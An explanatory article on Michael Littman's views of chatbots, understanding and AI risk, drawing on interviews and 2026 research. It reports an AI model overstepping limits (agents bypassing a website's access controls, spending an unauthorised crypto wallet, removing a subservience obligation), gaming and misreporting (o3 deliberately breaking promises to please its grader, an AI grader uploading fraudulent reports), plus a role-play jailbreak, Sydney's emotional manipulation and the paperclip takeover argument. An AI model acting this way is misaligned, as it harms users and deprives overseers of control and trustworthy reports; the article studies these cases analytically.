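# Michael Littman on Language Models, ChatGPT and Public Understanding of AI

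## Michael Littman and his explanation of how a chatbot works

Michael Littman is a computer scientist at Brown University who studies reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward or penalty for the outcome, and adjusts. He told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that he began as a college student in the 1980s with a home-made program for noughts and crosses, before he knew the method had a name. According to Brown Technology Innovations, he later chaired the panel that wrote the 2021 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100).

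In 2022 he joined the US National Science Foundation to run its division for Information and Intelligent Systems, which funds AI research. The post came with a budget of 200 million dollars a year, according to Brown University's *Michael Littman Appointed as Brown's Inaugural Associate Provost for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Man + Machine* (Baek, 2025) reports that he thought he had missed the exciting years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He became Brown's associate provost for AI in July 2025, and he co-chaired the Brown committee that reported on generative AI in teaching a year later. Most of his public comments on chatbots come from interviews he gave while at the foundation or as associate provost.

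### From next words to a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. The program is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Quanta Magazine (2025) outlines the training. Researchers set the strengths at random, so the first output is nonsense. Then they feed in blocks of text. For each block, the network predicts the next word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. After enough text, the predictions become very good.

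Each prediction is really a list of probabilities, one for every possible next word. (Models work in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, but "word" will do here.) The probabilities depend on the context: the text the model works from when it produces its next word, including the user's request. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, the probability of the next word given all the words so far. By the ordinary rules of probability, multiplying these terms together gives the probability of a whole text:

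$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

To write, the program draws one word from the list, adds it to the context, computes a new list and draws again.

A small example shows how much hangs on the context. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Context | Probability of "rest" | Probability of "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse leaned over the patient and said, "Now you must | 0.40 | 0.05 |
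| The pirate leaned over the prisoner and said, "Now you must | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The network, its connection strengths and the last five words are the same in both rows, but the most likely next word differs. The gap widens as the sentence continues. Suppose that after the pirate's "walk" the word "the" has probability 0.80, and "plank" after that has probability 0.90. Then "walk the plank" has probability 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about one in three. For the nurse, the same three words might have probability 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.001, or one in a million.

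A model with only this training continues text, and some of that text will be toxic. Companies therefore train it further before they sell it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods: more training on selected example conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. In the human-feedback method, people judge sample answers and researchers train a second model to predict those judgments. The second model's scores serve as the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Littman's student program for noughts and crosses had faced the same difficulty, because it had to work out how to play the start of a game from a result that came only at the end. A chatbot's score also usually comes only after the whole answer is finished.

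Littman distinguishes between what a model retains from training and what it picks up in conversation. Interviewed in the first half of 2025 for *AI Expert Dr. Michael Littman*, an episode of the podcast Digital Disruption, he explained that pre-training on internet text fixes the information stored in the network. A user can then supply a new fact, and the system can use it for a while because it is now part of the context. He also explained the word "agent", which in this field means an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, rather than only answering in conversation. His example was a chatbot that makes a reservation for its user.

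### The improviser and the Sydney conversation

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, Littman compared chatbots to "consummate improv artists" in Brown University's *Are AI chatbots off the rails* (2023). An improviser takes a scenario, accepts whatever the other players say and adds to it. The right scene can draw out a particular line, whether or not the improviser believes it. On Littman's account, a chatbot has no opinions or feelings of its own and draws on those that other people have expressed on the internet.

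His example was a trick that users were playing at the time. They told the program that it was no longer a chatbot but a playwright working on a play about racism, and that one of the characters was extremely racist. The program produced racist dialogue because that was a likely continuation of the text. People then cited the dialogue as a case of a chatbot being offensive. Littman was unimpressed: "Give it different contexts, and it says different things." The playwright in the prompt serves as context, like the pirate in the table.

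Littman had read a lot of these transcripts and found little in them surprising. The user usually leads the chatbot to the edge of a cliff, he said, and gives it a gentle push. Then he read one in the New York Times, a long conversation between a technology columnist and the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, code-named Sydney. The chatbot produced statements that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and later that the columnist was not happily married and would be happy only with Sydney. Littman gasped as he read it on his couch. It struck him more as a kind of emotional manipulation than as a chatbot responding to a user's push.

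These two reactions are a little hard to reconcile, because later in the same interview he explained the Sydney conversation in the usual way too. The columnist had kept asking about secret feelings, so the language that came back was "not so surprising". But that explanation was about the cause of the text, while his distress was about its effect on a reader. He was upset that some people would have such conversations while "emotionally off-center", and that the words could do them real harm. He had been debugging programs for most of forty years, and in his experience a program that misbehaves has usually gone wrong somewhere, but he thought this one had not.

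Harm to vulnerable users is now the subject of lawsuits. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the complaints, which mainly charge that the company made unfounded claims that a harmful product was safe. The states allege that ChatGPT has promoted, assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice, and encouraged paranoia and delusions. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, and private plaintiffs have brought more than a dozen cases. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders forcing changes to ChatGPT.

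OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI released a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

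The states' allegations cannot prove Littman's 2023 worry right, but they assign responsibility to OpenAI, which his comparison to improv does not. In that comparison, the user sets the scene and the program goes along with it. The states argue that OpenAI decided how readily its product would go along. They cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to make users dependent. If they are right, the chatbot's habit of accepting what users say and adding to it is partly a design choice.

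### How far the comparison holds

Shanahan and colleagues arrived at nearly the same image in May 2023. They wrote that a chatbot is closer to an improviser than to an actor with a script, because it does not settle on a role in advance. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits every answer. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. This shows that the chatbot did not choose an object at the start, and that each answer only reduced the set of possible objects. They concede that this would not apply to a system that first recorded an object in hidden notes. In their view, a conversation narrows down a chatbot's character in the same way that the answers narrow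 down the object.

That supports Littman's point about context well. But Shanahan and colleagues say their subject is the base model, before any reinforcement learning, and neither ChatGPT nor Sydney was a base model. Littman also left out the later training. He described training on billions of words of human text, but not the training that then gives a commercial chatbot its default character, the polite, helpful assistant that most users meet. A commercial chatbot therefore starts out much closer to a nurse than to a pirate, whereas an improviser with no part of their own would play either as readily.

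Lu and colleagues measured how stable the assistant character is in three models with downloadable weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the network's internal activity as it answered. In these recordings they found a direction that separates the default assistant from the other roles, and they used it to track how far a model had moved from the assistant at any point in a conversation. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of topic, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

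Their results support much of what Littman said. A model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message and hardly at all on its previous position, as one would expect of a program that responds to its context. Lu and colleagues also tested something close to the playwright trick, with prompts that told the models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these. Without the role, they gave harmful answers to similar questions at most 4.5% of the time. The later training clearly has a large effect, but a paragraph describing a role can undo most of it.

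Littman's remark that "People are messing with it" fits the playwright prompt better than the therapy-like conversations, in which users confide in a chatbot about their troubles. Emotional disclosure was among the kinds of message that moved the models furthest. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B drifted during a conversation with a simulated user in distress until its replies encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers prevented this by holding the model's internal activity within its normal range. The same method cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four tests of ability. The results show that models can drift without anyone trying to trick them, but they are weak evidence of how often the latest commercial chatbots do so, because all three models are small by the standards of late 2026 and the users were mostly simulated.

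Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested a wider range of 23 models, including frontier systems, for a milder kind of change. They copied a real coding session of 1,242 turns at 12 points and used the copies to ask each model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that tends to say it has no preferences in a fresh chat might name Python with the session in its context. Ding and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like they were, and 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than with a control text of the same length. Inserting a short reminder of the expected manner restored it in nearly all the models they tried it on.

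This seems at odds with Lu and colleagues' finding that chatbots stayed steady in coding, but their conversations were far shorter, and they measured internal activity while Ding and colleagues graded the wording. Saying it is fond of Python is also very different from how Sydney behaved. Both groups' evidence suggests that a commercial chatbot resembles an improviser with one well-rehearsed part, who keeps to it for most routine work but can slip out of it in the emotional conversations that worried Littman in 2023.

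### Why researchers did not expect it

The success of next-word prediction surprised nearly everyone in the field, and Littman includes himself. In the Digital Disruption interview, he recalled speaking with the man who first taught him machine learning, who had just given a talk at the National Science Foundation. Littman asked why neither of them had foreseen this success, since a program that predicts the next word accurately enough could, in principle, sound intelligent. His teacher answered that they just hadn't believed it. In Littman's retelling, they were "thinking too small" because no machine of the time had the data or computing power to test the idea fully.

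Littman thinks Alan Turing, a founder of computer science who wrote about machine intelligence in the 1940s and after, foresaw the general approach. For decades researchers tried to program intelligence directly. They built chess programs, for instance, by coding in the strategy of looking several moves ahead and working back to the best one. Littman said Turing had expected this to be too hard because nobody would get all the details right. Turing thought people should write only the part that learns, a machine that starts out like a baby, and leave the rest to experience. Littman thinks this is very like what happened, since programmers wrote code for learning from data and then "hit it with all the data that we can find".

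Language models resemble children more in their method than in their learning. Warstadt and Bowman (2022) estimate in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* that the most effective language models train on roughly a thousand times as much language as a typical child receives. Unlike a model in pre-training, a child can also act on the world and see what happens. The MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum also traces the idea of a machine that "starts like a baby and learns like a child" to Turing, but in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* he describes it as something still to be built.

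## Whether chatbots understand, have goals or threaten people

In the same February 2023 interview, Brown University said that the chatbots of the day clearly weren't self-aware and asked Littman what it would mean for an AI to be self-aware. Littman protested that he was no philosopher, but said a machine can't be sentient or self-aware until it considers the effects of its actions and whether they will help it achieve its goal, such as keeping itself in existence.

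Chatbots failed this test because they had broad knowledge but no goals. They also had no opinions or feelings of their own. Programs that played video games had limited goals but knew nothing outside the game. Nobody knew how to "knit these two threads together", so no program of the time was self-aware.

The argument needs a small repair, because a chess program already considers the effects of its moves and whether they lead to a win. It therefore seems to pass the test as worded, which is surely not what Littman meant. Presumably he also required broad knowledge, enough for the machine to take account of itself and its place in the world. His phrase "can't until" also describes only a requirement for self-awareness, so a machine could meet it without being self-aware.

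He was much more confident about what is possible in principle. He thought that intelligence is a computational process and that computers can carry out any such process, so people could one day build "something that was like a consciousness" in one. He saw nothing in the laws of the universe to prevent it. He also borrowed the idea that life comes in degrees from David Ackley, a University of New Mexico computer scientist with whom he has a podcast. A cow is very much alive, a rock is not, and a virus is somewhere in between. Future programs might also fall somewhere on that scale. They would not be people, but they might have experiences of their own and deserve "a certain respect".

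Littman's remarks about computation jump from intelligence to consciousness. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* quotes a definition that many philosophers would accept: a being is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that being. Seeing, bodily sensations and emotions are clear examples. A conscious being in this sense need not be very intelligent, so an account of intelligence as computation does not automatically explain consciousness. Self-awareness, as Littman described it, concerns what a machine takes into account when it acts, while understanding means grasping what words mean. His test addresses self-awareness, though he conflated it with sentience.

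### Understanding

Littman does not directly answer in any of these interviews whether a chatbot understands what it writes. He told Digital Disruption in 2025 that "the computer can understand you", but only in passing, while explaining that people still have to work out what they want a program to do. Later he said that for decades it was easier to write a world-class chess program than one that could grasp the moral of a children's story. He thought researchers had maybe started to solve problems of that kind.

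Littman was more interested in using chatbots to study what intelligence means. They can do much of what people think of as intelligent, but not all of it, so researchers can study the difference and ask what people meant by the word. This could make a question once left to philosophers "much more empirical". He agreed with the interviewer that people without a good account of intelligence would have trouble knowing whether they had built it.

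His remarks to Scallan in October 2026 come closer to a standard. She had asked what AI systems would need to make creative leaps like those animals make. Littman replied that if the answer to a problem is seven, a system must do more than announce the number. It "has to believe that the answer is seven". He was describing reinforcement learning, in which a system's answer has consequences for it. By that standard, a chatbot that types "seven" when the answer has no consequences for it has not shown that it believes anything. But Littman was talking about how a system learns to act well, so it would be a stretch to call this his definition of understanding words.

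Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, has answered the question with a flat no. In Brain Inspired's *BI 144 Emily M. Bender and Ev Fedorenko* (2022), a podcast episode from three months before ChatGPT's release, she explained why people are so ready to think otherwise. The sentence "have that report on my desk by Friday" seems clear, she pointed out, but a reasonable grammar of English allows 32 readings of it. For instance, the report could be about the desk, and Friday could be the name of its author. Listeners never notice these readings because they use what they know about the world and the speaker to work out what the speaker intends. They do this so automatically that they can easily do it with a machine's output too, and project an inner life onto the machine. Bender said that language is one of the main ways people learn about each other's inner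 lives, but is not itself an inner life.

This is a good reason not to treat fluent text as proof of understanding, but a weaker reason to think understanding is absent, since people who are too quick to see it could still sometimes be right. Evelina Fedorenko, an MIT cognitive scientist who appeared on the same episode, agreed that inferring thought from fluent language is a fallacy. But she thought a system could learn quite a lot of meaning just from how words go together, although some of that knowledge seemed brittle.

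Ellie Pavlick, who studies language models at Brown, thinks the question of whether they understand is still open and that researchers should break it into parts. In Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?*, she describes "understanding" as shorthand for a collection of things, one of which may simply be being human. She doubts that language models have the human part, but she won't say that they don't think, because in some respects they do. She isn't persuaded by the objection that a model is "just math", since anyone who studies the human mind scientifically expects to find some kind of model there too. Littman would presumably agree, but Pavlick is more candid about her grounds, saying that her belief that minds are computational is "based on nothing" and is more of a personality trait.

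Pavlick's lab asks language models to explain their own behavior and then checks the explanations against what the models do. Training favors explanations that sound likely, whether or not they are true, yet Pavlick was surprised by how often they were consistent with the behavior. Keyon Vafa, interviewed for Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), instead looks for a reliable world model, a stable but flexible framework that lets a system reason in unfamiliar conditions. A language model could do well on Pavlick's test and badly on Vafa's, and a single yes or no about whether it understands would hide that difference. Testing models in these ways is also much closer than Bender's answer to the empirical approach that Littman favored in 2025.

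### Agents with goals

Researchers have since combined the two approaches that nobody could combine in 2023. An agent of 2026 usually starts as a language model with broad knowledge and then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing software. It is hard to tell whether this training produces a goal or just habits that happen to earn rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the goal of pleasing the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to please it behaves exactly like a model trying to do what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore taught models that what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

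They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, and leaders at OpenAI who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. No document showed an AI acting on them, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise, or break it to complete the task. If $R$ is the share of attempts in which a copy broke its promise, the influence of the grader is the difference between the two copies:

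$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader rewards completion}) - R(\text{grader rewards honesty})$$

The models were an early and a late version from a single run of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

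The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so the same rate afterward is not a sign that they taught it to lie. The striking result is that it broke its promise only 9% of the time once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern with purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks around text in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leaders and against an invented European law. When the documents set these other authorities against each other, the results changed much less during training. So the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

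Littman's 2023 requirement was that a machine should consider its actions in light of a goal, and the late version of o3 comes close to meeting it. Its choice of action depended on what it had learned about which action would be rewarded. Sometimes it reasoned this through in writing. In one transcript it wrote that the leaders treat lying as a serious failure, reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. The experiment compares what the two copies did, so it does not depend on such transcripts. This matters because, as Pavlick points out, nothing requires a model's explanations to be true.

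That makes his claim that programs have either knowledge or goals, but not both, out of date. It does not show that o3 is aware of anything. His test sets a requirement for self-awareness, but meeting it is not proof, and a change in how often a model breaks promises does not reveal whether the model has experiences. The model's goal is also rather unclear. It might want reward for its own sake, or it might please the grader to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. The second motive would be very close to Littman's example of a machine that tries to maintain its own existence, but the method cannot distinguish between the two.

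The evidence of growth over training comes from one run of one model family, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The tested versions of o3 had no safety training, so these figures don't estimate how often any product on sale breaks its promises.

### Paper clips and fear

The best-known argument that a machine with a goal could be dangerous comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Littman retold it to Baek. In it, an AI system has the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. People might turn it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, so killing them would serve its goal. It could then make more paper clips from the iron in their blood, and later from the whole Earth and probably the neighboring part of the solar system. The system would need only a goal with no upper limit and enough skill and power to pursue it, so it could be dangerous without hating anyone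 or being aware of anything. Staying switched on and gathering materials would help with almost any such goal.

Soon after Littman joined the National Science Foundation in 2022, a colleague complained about the bare walls of his office, so he asked DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make a globe out of paper clips. Less than a minute later, his printer produced a picture of the Earth made of interlocking paper clips. The harmless result makes a good joke about Bostrom's argument, but it isn't evidence against it. DALL-E turns a description into a picture and stops. It had no lasting goal that a person could frustrate by turning it off, and it could do nothing except make pictures.

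Human intelligence is arguably not much greater than that of chimps, Littman told Digital Disruption, but chimps would go extinct if people stopped caring about them. A small advantage in intelligence can be enough for one species to control another's destiny, and AI that could outthink people might leave them in the chimps' position. He would not call this fear irrational. Some of his very close colleagues work on the problem, and he accepts that such an outcome is possible in principle. But he thinks the science-fiction outcomes are "overblown" and that people should not get very worked up about them.

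Part of his skepticism goes back to a 2016 workshop at New York University, where some participants presented AI as an imminent threat to human existence. When he talked to them in detail, he found that they weren't really sure, and he came away thinking that they had knowingly exaggerated to get attention. He also said that if the problem is important and the best minds should work on it, frightening them is a mistake, because fear is "not a good motivator for creativity". He thinks a playful frame of mind is much better for conceptual breakthroughs.

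None of this is strong evidence about how large the danger is. Some advocates may have overstated their case in 2016, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on their sincerity. Littman gave no evidence for his claim about fear and creativity, which is advice on how to work on the problem and would be equally good advice if the danger were enormous. His one reason for expecting things to go well is that people and societies are very adaptive. That may be right about most of the changes AI brings, but it is less reassuring about the chimp scenario, where the problem is that the less intelligent species no longer controls what it has to adapt to.

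When people ask Littman whether they should be concerned about AI, his standard answer is "it's not as bad as you think". He explained in Brown University's *Q&A with Michael Littman* (2025) that he means some of it is bad, but not in the extreme form that sometimes appears in the press.

### Who is in charge

"Programs are not in charge, they're programs," Littman said in *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast write-up from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). He described AI as a set of ideas and perhaps some software, not magic or an evil spirit.

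A year later there was considerable evidence against this. After Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was hacked in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. The page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent doing a research task got around a government website's access controls after the site blocked its first request, and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical, but the agent carried on.

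In another case, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. It too questioned whether it had permission, but then reasoned that the wallet was public, that anyone could steal the funds at any time, and that they were "effectively abandoned". The agent belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family. Højmark and colleagues note that the evaluation group METR had recorded a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

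All four incidents that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, and the company did not know about three of them until August or September. These dates are awkward for Littman, because it is hard for a company to be in charge of something it doesn't know is happening. OpenAI had also left part of the supervision to other programs. An AI grader scored the hospital agent's work and did not consistently flag how the agent had got the data. On 6 October another AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks automated graders may have helped cause the Hugging Face incident. He argues that a grader that misses cheating still rewards it, which makes the same cheating more likely next time. This fits what Højmark and colleagues found in o3.

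The best reply on Littman's behalf is that being "in charge" means having the final say and being responsible. People at OpenAI gave the agents their tasks and internet access, and chose the programs that graded them. Once they discovered the problem, they blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended their monitoring. Forlini reports no attempt by the hospital agent or the wallet agent to resist. Both look like programs that were far too persistent about their work, not like evil spirits. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a September case that fits this reply less well, in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

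The reply works well as a claim about responsibility, since a company should not be allowed to blame its software. It is weaker as reassurance, because Bostrom's machine is also a program that is too persistent about its work, not an evil spirit. The agent that spent someone else's cryptocurrency did, on a tiny scale, what the paper-clip argument predicts. It took resources that were not its own because they would help it finish its work. It did not then protect itself from being turned off, which is the step that makes the argument frightening.

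The danger also doesn't depend on whether the agents understood what they were doing. Bender worried about people relying on these systems because she thought the systems understood nothing. She told Brain Inspired in 2022 that false beliefs about what they do would lead people to put too much faith in them and give them too much autonomy.

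## What he says language models can and cannot do

Littman made his boldest claim about the limits of language models in a Q&A with FedScoop, a news site that covers technology in the US government. The Q&A is undated but almost certainly comes from 2023. When it was published, chatbots were already famous, and federal agencies were still planning a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers. The pilot was running by April 2025.

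Littman had been reading documents in which other governments said they expected AI to help solve the climate crisis. He told FedScoop that unless somebody had already written down the solution, language models could not "articulate something that we haven't already thought of". He thought they were very good at talking about things on the internet, including some solved problems.

He also said he was "very, very skeptical" that "the systems that we have now" could produce good solutions to problems people hadn't discussed. This is a much safer claim, because it covers only the models of the time. The climate remark may have been meant just as narrowly, since he spoke of "these language models". But his reason would apply to any program that learns from existing text, including the models of 2026, so the general claim needs to be tested separately.

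### Ideas that nobody had written down

The general claim looks doubtful even before the test, because training on old text doesn't rule out new ideas. A language model gives some probability to every possible string of words, so it has some chance of producing a correct proof of an unsolved theorem. That chance may be extremely small, and wrong proofs will far outnumber correct ones. The practical problem is to make good ideas likely enough to turn up, and to recognize them when they do.

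The test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

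Claude had failed at the same problem only months before. In August, Anthropic published a smaller result that Claude had found after being asked to resolve the hypothesis. The company presented it as an example of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas, which is much closer to Littman's view than the November proof is.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky says that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. His point responds to a skeptic who might suspect that AI only solves famous problems that happen to suit it. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

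The general claim is therefore false, at least in mathematics. It is harder to settle how much credit Claude deserves for the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He also says Claude came up with a vital step near the end. Even if most of the credit is his, one new idea from Claude is enough to contradict the claim that language models can't produce new ideas.

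The Riemann proof is little help to the governments whose documents Littman had been reading. A computer can't check a climate plan the way it can check a proof, and much of the difficulty is getting countries to carry one out. In the meantime, AI can help with parts of scientific problems. In August 2025, Littman gave Brown University the example of particle physics, where accelerators produce more data than anyone can store and researchers use AI to keep only the interesting part.

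Littman also told FedScoop that machine learning saves people from working out every detail of a system but leaves them with less control. When a chatbot behaves strangely, he said, "there's no obvious way to intervene to fix it". Older AI systems follow rules that people wrote and can inspect and change. Littman expected the eventual solution to combine the two approaches, a forecast that has held up better than his other one. The National Science Foundation kept funding logic-based research while language models got most of the attention.

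The Riemann proof came from combining a language model with Lean, a logic-based system. The language model helped to find the argument, and Lean checked it. Littman described a different division of labor. He said many researchers wanted to use the language model as a front end, an easy way for people to express what they were trying to do.

*How Javier Gómez-Serrano is using AI to solve the most elusive question* (2026), from Littman's own university, Brown, describes another kind of combination, in which neural networks have the laws of physics built in. Unlike standard networks, which start with no knowledge of their problem, these start with the equations of fluid flow, so their analysis stays consistent with known physics. Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician, has used them to find cases in which related equations break down and give infinite answers.

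### Settling into a job

Littman's Digital Disruption interview appeared on 7 April 2025, according to My Podcast Data's *Digital Disruption with Geoff Nielson*. In the transcript, Info-Tech Research Group's *This Is Why Everything You Know About AI Is Wrong*, the host asked what the next ChatGPT would be. Littman mentioned agents, but thought the bigger breakthrough would be a machine that could start a new job.

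Littman said that even a smart, educated person who joins an organization has to learn how people there talk about the work, what the organization is trying to do and how it weighs one aim against another. He said AI had no equivalent. It lacked an "intermediate level of learning", between pre-training and the current conversation, that would let a system pick up a new fact, process or relationship and still have it six months later. He admitted that this sounded like human resources, "the most boring thing possible", but thought much of the value would come from it.

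His point is easier to see in symbols. A model's next word depends on two things, the context $c$ and the connection strengths in its network, usually written $\theta$:

$$P(w \mid c;\, \theta)$$

Pre-training sets $\theta$, and a conversation changes only $c$. A chatbot with a memory feature typically saves notes $m$ from earlier conversations and puts the relevant ones back into the context:

$$P(w \mid m, c;\, \theta)$$

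Notes can preserve a fact for six months, and one line is enough to record that an office calls its customers "members". Notes are much less suited to what a new employee learns by practice, such as which of the boss's urgent requests can wait, because people often can't put it into words. The model's parameters, $\theta$, also stay the same however long the chatbot has been in use. Memory features have therefore filled the factual part of Littman's gap better than the part about joining an organization.

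Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, thinks the rest of the gap calls for a different kind of system. In 1988 David Ackley told Littman about a paper of Sutton's, which gave Littman a name for what he had been doing with noughts and crosses. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton rejects the view that learning is a separate phase that comes before use: "All learning is continual." Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sutton's new lab gives him an interest in calling the problem unsolved, but his decision to start it suggests that one of the field's leading researchers did not think existing models had solved the problem 15 months after Littman's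 interview.

The host also asked whether artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly capable as a person, was around the corner. Littman gave no date. He said the founders of the field had wanted a single system that could see, decide and use language, but this was too hard to build, so researchers split it into separate specialties. Now one technology, the neural network, worked in all of them, and it made sense to try to combine them. For most of his career the big breakthrough had stayed ten years away, and he found it "stunning" that it finally seemed to be getting closer.

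But he didn't think "we're there yet". People do many things without being able to explain how, so they underestimate how much there is to imitate. He accepted that just building bigger machines might produce general intelligence by accident, but thought they would more likely fall well short, because nobody knows what getting there involves.

If nobody knows how much work remains, that is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts but a poor reason to expect a long wait. The forecasters who expected the Riemann proof around 2035 were still off by about nine years a week before it appeared.

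### Insight and entry-level work

In August 2025 Littman told Brown University that the technology was "still not showing deep insight", but that its broad competence made it a powerful tool for many practical problems. He didn't define "deep insight". If it means supplying the idea that solves a problem after experts have failed, AI did this in mathematics fifteen months later. But success with proofs is a poor guide to how well AI will do in ordinary professional work, where a computer can seldom confirm that an answer is right.

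His view of AI's effect on jobs shifted during 2025. In April he said that for the foreseeable future AI tools were much better suited to "supporting" people at work than to replacing them. He thought journalists who greeted each advance as the end of human labor were missing the complexity of what people do. By August he told Brown University that AI was already having some effect, including slower hiring for entry-level jobs. He said chatbots seemed particularly good at what companies expect from new hires, so universities would have to help graduates "leapfrog" those jobs and start at a higher level.

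This is awkward for Littman, who had said in April that no machine could settle into a job like a new employee. Both can be true. A chatbot may do a new hire's routine first-year work well enough, but a chatbot with fixed connections won't come to know the organization thoroughly over five years, as an employee will. A company that gives the routine work to AI saves money now but may later find that it has nobody to promote. Littman's advice to leapfrog also leaves open where graduates would get the experience that the lower jobs used to give them.

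The line between supporting and supplanting is also less clear than he made it sound. If AI helps four analysts do the work of five, it has supported all four without replacing any, but the firm needs one fewer analyst. The easiest way to reduce the number is to skip a round of hiring, which hurts people who haven't started yet.

Littman offered no figures for the slowdown in entry-level hiring. Companies also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or sales are weak, so a general fall wouldn't show that AI was responsible. The evidence would be stronger if the fall were concentrated in occupations where chatbots do most of what beginners used to do, while experienced workers in those occupations kept their jobs.

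### Why proofs are easier than housework

By October 2026 Littman had an explanation for why AI had moved so quickly in mathematics. He told Scallan that a system needs to face the consequences of its decisions, and that researchers can arrange this in mathematics because a computer can verify a proof.

The training runs in a loop. The model proposes a proof, and a checker such as Lean accepts or rejects it. The training procedure turns the verdict into a reward $R$, say 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, and adjusts the network before the model tries again. In a simple version, the adjustment is

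$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{proof} \mid \text{problem})$$

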